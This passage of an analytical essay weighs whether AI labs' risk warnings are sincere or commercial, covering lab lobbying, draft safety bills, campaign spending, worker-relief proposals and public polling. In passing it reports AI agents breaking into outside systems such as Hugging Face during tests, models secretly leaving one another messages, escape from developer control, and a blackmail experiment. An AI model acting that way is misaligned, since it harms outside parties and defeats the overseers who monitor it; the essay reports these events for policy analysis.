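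It is hard to see why anyone would have wanted these attacks. They spoiled the tests, harmed outsiders who could sue, and gave politicians a reason to intervene. They were also too small to upset any social order. Amodei used the Hugging Face attack to argue for slower development, which someone hoping for more such attacks would be unlikely to do.

It is harder to say whether the labs were reckless. People are reckless when they know about a risk and go ahead without good reason. OpenAI's models had been able to leave one another messages for months, and the company discovered this only after the attack. That was poor supervision, but the company could not knowingly ignore something it hadn't noticed. Newport compares the tests to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest. One of his readers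 objected that labs have to test agents that work unsupervised for long periods, because competitors and criminals will use such agents whatever the labs do. The reader is probably right that the tests are needed, but a lab can run most of them on machines with no connection to the outside world.

Disconnecting the machines from the internet is close to the kind of easy precaution that distinguishes a lab that wants harm from one that only risks it. Anthropic took this precaution, but slowly. On 9 October, after finding more incidents, which it called less severe, it extended an existing ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes the announcement. A lab that wanted break-ins would have looked for reasons to keep the connection, while one as frightened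 as its essays suggested might have disconnected every machine in July. Ten weeks of partial measures look more like the response of a busy company that underestimated a problem, though it had less excuse for doing so after the first incident.

The companies deserve some credit for disclosing what happened, though less for the worst cases. OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face could have gone public itself. Anthropic had more to lose by reporting minor incidents that outsiders might never have noticed. Even those reports had mixed effects, because customers who read that a model broke into a company also learn how capable it is.

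### Planning for a revolt

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) appeared in Axios on the day that Anthropic extended its ban. It reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI disaster. They expected the disaster to be a large cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that it would come within six to twelve months. The executives knew that Congress would not regulate AI yet, but they wanted to shape the laws it would consider after a disaster.

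These exercises could be preparation, opportunism or a sign that the companies want the disaster. Preparation explains a good deal of this. Companies and armies often rehearse emergencies, and OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. No lab could rule out such a disaster just by being careful with its own models. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and who asked Anthropic's Claude Code only for help finding somewhere to sell it.

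The executives believed that a catastrophe was coming, possibly from their own products, but their planning was mainly about educating members of Congress. A chemical company that rehearses for a leak does not want one, but its neighbours would think less of it if the rehearsal were mostly about how to talk to legislators. It is fair to call the executives opportunistic for putting much of their effort into the politics of the week after.

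Evidence that the executives want upheaval is much harder to find. They expected the public to turn against them and Democrats to move quickly to shut AI down, and some politicians were already proposing to pause advanced AI or ban superintelligence. Such a revolt would close their companies. Several AI chief executives had told Axios privately that they were nervous about a "ban AI" movement. According to Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, which summarises a report in The Economist, others feared an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident that would turn the public against their technology.

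The plan is more troubling if the executives are sincere. Someone who believes that humanity needs strict rules for AI, and that Congress will pass them only after a disaster, has a reason to hope for a small disaster soon. A purely commercial executive has no such reason. Amodei has publicly argued that strict rules are needed, and Curi's report suggests that some lab leaders believe something like the claim about Congress. To want the harm, they would also have to think that the rules were worth the victims and that an angry Congress would pass the right ones. Nothing Curi reports suggests that they think so. If they did, they would probably neglect easy safeguards while they waited for political support, but Anthropic was cutting its remaining tests off from the internet on the day her article appeared.

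## What companies ask of governments

A lab's requests to governments are better evidence of what it wants than its essays are. To get something from a legislature, a company has to state its request and usually has to pay people to argue for it. American law also requires companies to report much of what they spend on lobbying. However, a company can still praise a strict law in public while asking for a weak one in private.

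### Bootleggers and Baptists

Critics of the labs most often suspect regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Even a rule that treats everyone alike can do this. If every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on outside audits, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 10%. The large lab might welcome the rule even if the audits never found anything.

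Other people may support the same rule for better reasons. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave the standard example in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays because they thought it wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers benefited without having to argue for it.

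In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco. Health charities had campaigned for the law for years, and so had Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, which sold about half the cigarettes in the country. Philip Morris's main rivals opposed the bill and called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The law restricted advertising, which made it harder for smaller brands to win over Marlboro smokers. Most new tobacco products would need the agency's permission, while those already on the market could stay. The agency could not ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero. Congress also banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but allowed menthol, which sold far more.

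The law's individual clauses were more informative than Philip Morris's support for it, because anyone could work out who would pay for each one and which powers the regulator would never have. The support itself did not show that the company had started to care about its customers' health, or that the law was bad for them. AI proposals can be examined clause by clause in the same way, though a single lab may be both the Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from it.

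### The charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

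Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had turned to the states only because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could help the whole industry, much as labels help people buy food. He also hoped to avoid a restrictive reaction like the one the nuclear industry had met. That last reason is partly commercial, since a company may accept light rules now to escape heavy ones later.

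California's SB 53, the law at the centre of the dispute, puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is a good answer to Sacks's complaint about start-ups. Amodei also said at the time that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers.

By March 2026, Sacks had changed his accusation. On the All-In podcast, he said Anthropic's motive might be ideological, but that its policies were still a form of regulatory capture because they created "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". The conservative campaign site MRC Free Speech America quotes him approvingly. Sacks objected in particular that developers would need permission from Washington to release models or sell advanced chips abroad.

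This claim is about the rules' effects, not Anthropic's motives. A sincere lab could help large companies by asking for safety rules, just as the Baptists helped the bootleggers without wanting to. Sacks had a better case on chips. Limits on selling chips to China hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic very little, so its support for them is almost no evidence of whether it is sincere.

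### Positions on state laws

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one under which the state would generally punish companies for causing harm, not for taking too few precautions beforehand. After the legislature changed the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it.

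Amodei described his own part two years later in a post, which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He had thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. So he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor.

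He offered this as proof of commitment, though it also shows how closely he was involved in softening the bill. But if Anthropic's motives were purely commercial, it could have stayed quiet and let its larger rivals, which were already fighting the bill, take the blame for defeating it. Anthropic's support is modest evidence of sincerity, since the bill would have applied to Anthropic too.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required less. Large developers have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, The Decoder reports, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Anthropic already published a safety policy, so it had an advantage over less open competitors, which now had to publish theirs.

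New York's RAISE Act fits that pattern less well. When the state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic took no official position, and Clark criticised it as too broad. He worried that fines of several million dollars for technical breaches could hurt smaller companies, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not trying to crush them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law that December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

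The two companies differed more over whether Congress should override the states. OpenAI asked the White House for a federal override in March 2025. A few months later, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. By Amodei's account, Anthropic then promoted bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than SB 53, and played a key part in passing the strongest state law, in Illinois.

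Companies usually prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, because each extra set adds legal work and takes time. Anthropic was asking for more regulators with power over its models, in states where it could not control the final wording of the laws. Commercial motives don't easily explain this, unless the company thought the state laws would push Congress into passing a milder national law.

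OpenAI's record is easier to explain by commercial interest. It resisted rules that would have burdened it and accepted those that would not. A developer that sincerely believed state laws would slow useful technology without making it safer would have done the same. Neither record suggests a wish for upheaval, because the rules OpenAI resisted were burdensome enough for any company to dislike.

### Money for elections

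The two sides later paid for rival campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they work independently of the candidates. A second network, Public First, formed some months later to oppose Leading the Future and says it supports tighter regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries.

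They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, on one candidate, Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him. He lost in June, and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and its network still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog said this broke disclosure rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost. Public First called the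 losses a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an interest in saying so.

Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. MRC Free Speech America put Anthropic's donations at $20 million by March. These sums are large in politics but small for Anthropic, whose share sale in November raised about four thousand times as much.

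Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger total of more than $180 million from OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and compares their efforts to those of the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. This is a fair complaint about money in politics, because Amodei's donations also buy influence that ordinary voters lack. But the total is misleading as evidence about motives, because it adds together people who were paying to defeat each other.

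Brockman's donations show that he wanted something different from what some of his colleagues were asking for. While Leading the Future, which he helped fund, was campaigning against a candidate who had written a safety law, OpenAI's chief scientist was preparing to write that no lab had solved the safety problem. Brockman had asked "How do we win?" in 2017, and his donations suggest that he was still asking that question.

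### The bill Anthropic wrote

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic and leaves some penalties blank. But a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Critics could compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July with support from both parties.

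A claim of regulatory capture depends first on whom the rules cover. Anthropic's draft would apply to anyone who had started to train a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, so the draft would reach some developers that SB 53 does not cover. A revenue test of $500 million should keep the heaviest duties off small companies. Compliance costs would still be a far greater burden for a company just above that line than for Anthropic, and this disparity comes closest to what Sacks alleged.

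Anthropic's bill would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic and its main American rivals already do most of this under state law, so these requirements would add little to their burden. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the bill improves on the FRONTIER Act in its clauses on companies' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. Those clauses would burden Anthropic as much as any other developer, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and the company's models had broken into outside systems that summer.

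Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models every 180 days. They would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. But the labs could choose and pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The draft sets no licensing requirements or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

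This clause is hard to explain as an attack on rivals. A lab that was proud of its safety work and wanted to hurt less careful rivals would ask for strict examiners, expecting to pass while those rivals failed. Lenient examiners help every lab, especially careless ones.

The clause on stopping a dangerous model drew the most anger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. None of the break-ins that labs disclosed that summer seems to have done harm on this scale.

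Commerce would also have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could initially suspend the model for 45 days. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

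The proposal would forbid any other federal "department, agency, or officer" to suspend a model. Anthropic had a particular reason to want this after that summer's export controls on two of its models. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, said the new power would not replace export controls or other national security powers. His statement is hard to reconcile with the proposal's wording.

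Finally, the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that state laws on child safety and civil rights would survive. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same laws as Anthropic's draft. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from June that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. Anthropic's draft would go further by also preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would therefore cancel much of what Anthropic had helped to pass in Illinois.

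The Commerce Department also could never write standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe. Only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible because Clark had recently said AI might be fully improving itself within a year, and someone who believes that should want a regulator that can change its rules faster than Congress passes laws.

Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting developers to need the government's permission, but this draft would not require permission, and the government would struggle to stop them. Hashim thinks the company's business interests prevailed. He quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worried more about rules being enforced against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. That motive is commercial, but it is different from wanting to keep out competitors.

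A sincere fear could also explain some of it. In January Amodei had listed governments that use AI to seize power among the main dangers, and someone with that worry might not want officials to be able to shut down a company they dislike. But that fear would not explain letting evaluators certify themselves. Amodei also wrote in January that governments should impose "the least burden necessary" and start with limited rules until the evidence for stronger ones improved. By his own account the evidence had improved by 12 September, when he called for the industry to slow down, and someone at Anthropic last edited the draft seventeen days after that.

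*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a post in which Cimino replied to critics. Cimino said the draft put existing proposals into legal language at the request of a few congressional offices, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. He said the company had taken its threshold for harm from California law and was willing to reconsider it. The company would also rewrite the override so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down its models. He defended the principle that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". Mowshowitz answered that a catastrophe may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

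In December Amodei said he had never read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a serious attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He took responsibility for the broad override and for letting staff package the text as if it were a complete bill. His account may well be true, but his spokesperson had said in October that Congress should act on these policies. If he paid the draft little attention, it may show what Anthropic's lawyers and lobbyists ask for when he is not closely involved.

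His post drew new accusations, including that he wanted strict rules to suppress open models, which anyone can download and run. Such rules could especially hurt developers of open models, because they cannot recall a model they have given away. But the leaked draft only weakly supports this accusation, since it would have made blocking any model difficult.

Amodei had proposed much stronger principles by then. In his essay of 30 November he asked for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside every leading lab, and a legal speed limit on using new models to build better ones. The lab with the strongest model, which at the time was Anthropic, would lose most from the speed limit. If the company puts these principles into a bill and defends them when its rivals object, that will be much better evidence of sincerity than its October draft. However, he made the proposal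 after six weeks of criticism, so embarrassment may have been part of his motive.

### Relief for displaced workers

A lab's position on safety bills is weak evidence of whether it wants mass unemployment. Its attitude to relief for workers is a better test, because a lab that hoped for upheaval would resist even relief it wouldn't have to pay for.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recommends better data on which jobs AI is changing, and Anthropic publishes some of its own. He wants AI companies to encourage customers to use models to do more work with the same staff, rather than the same work with fewer people. He says employers should try to move workers to new roles, and that very rich companies might eventually keep paying people whose work they no longer need. He adds that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Since none of this would be enough,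 he also supports higher taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. He sees these measures as ways to gain time, which someone hoping for a sudden collapse would not want.

OpenAI published its own list in April 2026, in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI, higher taxes on capital, less reliance on taxing wages, trials of a four-day week without loss of pay, and unemployment benefits that would expand automatically when job losses passed a certain level. The automatic benefits are particularly hard to reconcile with a wish for upheaval, because they would reach people just as anger was rising, without waiting for a political crisis to force them through.

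Sam Altman was interested in a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, before ChatGPT existed. He announced plans for a study in 2016, while he was running Y Combinator. The non-profit OpenResearch carried it out, giving 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Altman helped raise about $60 million for it, including $14 million of his own. Those who received the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent more on food, rent and helping relatives.

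He went further in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. He proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, that landowners pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and that the proceeds be distributed to every adult. He estimated that each of 250 million Americans could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. OpenAI would presumably have to hand over some of its own shares too.

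Altman later suggested a version that suits OpenAI better. In a 2024 podcast he wondered whether people might one day receive a share of an advanced model's computing power instead of cash, which they could use, sell or give away. He also co-founded Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to prove they are human and that its founders have presented as a possible way to distribute a basic income. Someone who suspects commercial motives could conclude that he wants to supply both the AI that makes a new welfare system necessary and the system itself.

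The labs have spent much less than such plans would require. Paying 250 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3 trillion a year, so only a government could do it, and a lab can recommend it without expecting to pay for it soon. The labs' own programmes are smaller and more practical. Anthropic has funded research on AI and employment, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it would certify ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Retraining doesn't hasten an upheaval, but teaching that many people to use AI also creates customers, so OpenAI's programme is poor evidence that it is worried.

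### A new society or protection against revolt

Some of these plans aim at a different kind of society. If every citizen owned part of the economy and lived partly on the proceeds, wages would matter much less, and Altman presented this as an improvement. Critics who say lab leaders want to remake society can fairly cite him.

Anyone who claims that Altman wants unemployment to bring about the change he proposes would still need evidence. He proposed changing the tax system through ordinary legislation, early, while most people still had jobs. Someone following Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy of using unemployment to provoke a backlash would want the payments he proposed to arrive late or not at all.

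Amodei gives fear of revolt as a reason for sharing the wealth. In the same January essay, he warns billionaires that if they do not support a good version of higher taxes, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". The argument goes back at least to the 1880s, when the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions, partly to protect the monarchy by keeping workers from turning to the socialists.

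AI companies' requests for economic relief are better explained by a wish to prevent revolt than by a wish for one. A frightened founder would want relief because mass unemployment would be terrible for other people, but even a selfish founder would want it, because angry voters might break up his company or, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, take half of it. The two would probably disagree about how much relief to offer, since the selfish founder would stop once voters had calmed down, even if many people were still poor.

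The labs' political money has so far gone mainly into the fight over who should regulate their models. If a lab is as worried about jobs as its forecasts suggest, it could spend a similar amount supporting a law that pays laid-off workers part of their old wages, and ask Congress to fund it by taxing AI companies before the layoffs come.

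## Whether warnings pay: evidence from customers, investors and the public

The commercial reading assumes that warnings help the company that issues them. The upheaval reading doesn't have to assume anything about warnings, since the AI itself would do the damage, but one version holds that frightening people helps to unsettle society. Both assumptions are about how other people react, so researchers can test them without knowing what executives think.

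### Extinction and everyday harms

The most thoroughly tested claim is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI causing a catastrophe. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

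Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If this had distracted them from present harms, their concern about those harms should have fallen, but in the first study their rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. The only sign of distraction came in the second study, where people rated the impact of present harms, if they happened, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in the third and largest study, which had 4,800 participants.

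These results are strong evidence against the simple version of the argument, though five headlines in one sitting are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. They are less relevant to Kayser-Bril's example, the European Union's AI Act, because he was writing about politicians. Survey respondents can give every danger a higher score, but a regulator with forty staff has to take people off one problem to put them on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, also treats the effect on regulators' attention and on funding as an open question.

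### Whether a dangerous machine sounds like a useful one

The advertising argument depends on people inferring that an AI powerful enough to do harm would also be good at their work. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this inference in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They questioned 97 Americans with no background in computing before and after showing them excerpts from three published warnings, including Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment.

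The warnings left readers with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. Readers' views of AI's ability, measured by whether it would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, hardly changed. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the answers would be if the reading had an effect and if it had none. The combined answers about replacing people were about seven times as probable if the reading had no effect, while the answers about society were about 147,000 times as probable if it had one.

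The group was small, and Hou and colleagues did not compare its changes with those of people who had read something harmless. They also asked about AI's abilities in ten to twenty years, whereas customers care about what a product can do now.

Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described the systems as thinking and deciding, and others described them as tools. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. Seymour complained that talk of a model's goals makes it sound like a mind, but this experiment suggests that hearing such talk in a single sitting has little effect on opinions. He could fairly answer that the participants had already heard it for years.

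Business customers matter more to the labs than survey volunteers do, and here the evidence goes against the advertising argument, at least for warnings about jobs. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in Britain and the United States one of three two-minute videos, which summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, summarised evidence that it displaces workers, or gave plain facts about AI companies. The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which means about two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the average of the plain-facts group. The video about productivity had no effect on average, probably because most managers already believed it.

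The managers were reporting intentions, and the video cited research rather than the head of a lab. The same forecast could also put off a middle manager who worries about her team but sell the product to a chief executive who wants a smaller wage bill. But Merritt and colleagues point out that managers can slow or stall the adoption of a technology their bosses have bought.

Warnings could also benefit labs by leading to rules that suit them. A company that wanted less regulation would do better to praise its product. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans and found that favourable ones lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A lab that warns of disaster gives up that advantage, unless it wants rules for their own sake or expects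 them to hurt its rivals more.

### Investors

In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* stated the usual view that describing AI as dangerous helps companies raise money but is "a scary pitch to consumers". Its example was Anthropic's $30 billion share sale, which valued the company at $380 billion.

That sale shows that investors will pay a great deal for a company that warns of catastrophe, but not that the warnings raised the price, since investors were also buying a share of fast-growing revenue. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the whole boom, in which ChatGPT, rather than fear, attracted the investment, and the investment then gave people more reason to worry.

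Economists typically use an event study to separate the effect of one announcement from everything else. They estimate how a share would normally have moved that day, given the rest of the market, and treat the difference between that and its actual move as the effect of the news. Suppose a lab's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 2% on the day of a warning, the shares should fall 3%. If they fall only 1%, the difference of two percentage points suggests that investors liked the warning.

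Nobody could measure how Anthropic's share price responded to a warning until the company went public, because a private company has a new price only when somebody buys a stake. Amodei's second essay on pacing came out soon after the shares began trading, but it also announced the training delay, so a move in the price could reflect the expected loss of sales as easily as the warning. The fall in AI shares during the September warnings is evidence against the theory that warnings raise share prices, but investors may have been reacting to the prospect of regulation. Finding a pattern would require many announcements, some frightening and some cheerful.

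### What the public believes

Americans have become more worried about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think it does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, and that 79% expect it to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

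The labs' warnings may have contributed to this, but so may layoffs, electricity bills and people's own experience of chatbots. Gallup's 2026 figure for harm is almost the same as its 2023 figure of 40%, so opinion has returned to about where it was soon after ChatGPT appeared.

Fear has not made people trust the companies. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, and that 20% of adults under 30 do. Its question covers every business that uses AI, not only the developers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey about the developers specifically. Of about 10,000 people in five Western countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

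People can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In spring 2026 the polling firm Slingshot Strategies read 1,087 Americans a statement by Elon Musk that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and recorded their spoken answers. The firm's *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that many thought the warning was right, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the danger. Several raised, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. Anthropic's refusal of military surveillance and weapons work got a better response, and people in both parties praised it. The public seems to have noticed that Anthropic was giving something up and not just making a statement.

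Lab heads are not very persuasive when they warn of the danger either. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 to test arguments for AI safety rules. The first script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which somewhat convinced liberals but not conservatives. The second described the break-in at Hugging Face instead. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the second script worked much better, but it gives no figures, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script. Most participants had not heard of the break-in until the researchers described it, which supports the view that accidents do not persuade people unless somebody explains them.

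The polling that best supports a commercial motive is about slowing AI development. In August 2026, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* found that 72% of Americans wanted to pause or slow it. Among people who use AI every day, 78% wanted this, and 72% said a slowdown would make them trust AI models more. The poll gave labs reason to think their best customers might reward them for calling for caution, and Amodei made such a call less than a month later. But people often tell pollsters they would reward good behaviour and then buy the best product anyway.

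### Backlash

The clearest harm to the labs is opposition to the data centres they depend on. In a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Much of this opposition is about energy costs and would exist without any talk of extinction. Safety rules might reduce it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead. A company that wants to keep building therefore has a selfish reason to support some regulation.

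A ban on superintelligence or Bernie Sanders's public-ownership bill would be harder to recover from. The public does not seem to want a ban, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, and links him to a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, thinks apocalyptic language from executives contributes to such violence because people who expect the end of the world are more willing to take extreme risks. Her explanation is plausible, but she doesn't show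 that the suspect got his belief from executives. He could have got it from the labs' fiercest critics, who were making the same prediction before the executives were.

A cynical lab might still profit from warnings, because it keeps the benefit and shares the cost with its rivals. Suppose five labs of equal size divide the market. A warning earns the lab that issues it 3, in investment and recruits, and costs the industry 10, in lost customers and stricter rules. The lab bears a fifth of the cost, which is 2, and comes out ahead by 1, while its four rivals lose 2 each. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, they would explain why other technology companies dislike the warnings so much. In this example, a lab with more than 30% of the market would lose by warning, so a cynical lab should go quiet as it grows. Anthropic became louder as it overtook its rivals, so either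 the benefits grew too or it had another reason to warn.

Someone who wanted unrest would not want this kind, because it would delay the new society that AI was supposed to bring, or take control of it away from the founders. In April the violence reached a founder's home. A committed revolutionary might accept that risk, but only if he believed he could survive the anger and then direct it.

He would also choose different warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public against AI's risks, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. Yet the labs' warnings of extinction grew louder during 2026, while Amodei and Altman reportedly softened their forecasts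 of job losses.

Even job losses might not produce a revolt, so a plan that depends on unemployed workers rising up could fail. In the same project's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred feared this response.

### From incentive to motive

Proof that warnings bring in investment would show that labs have a reason to issue them, but not that this is why they do. Similarly, a dentist who earns money from every cavity she finds has an incentive to find them, and a patient may reasonably want a second opinion, but the incentive doesn't show that she invented a particular cavity. To show that the money influenced her, one would need to know whether she finds fewer cavities when she is on a fixed salary.

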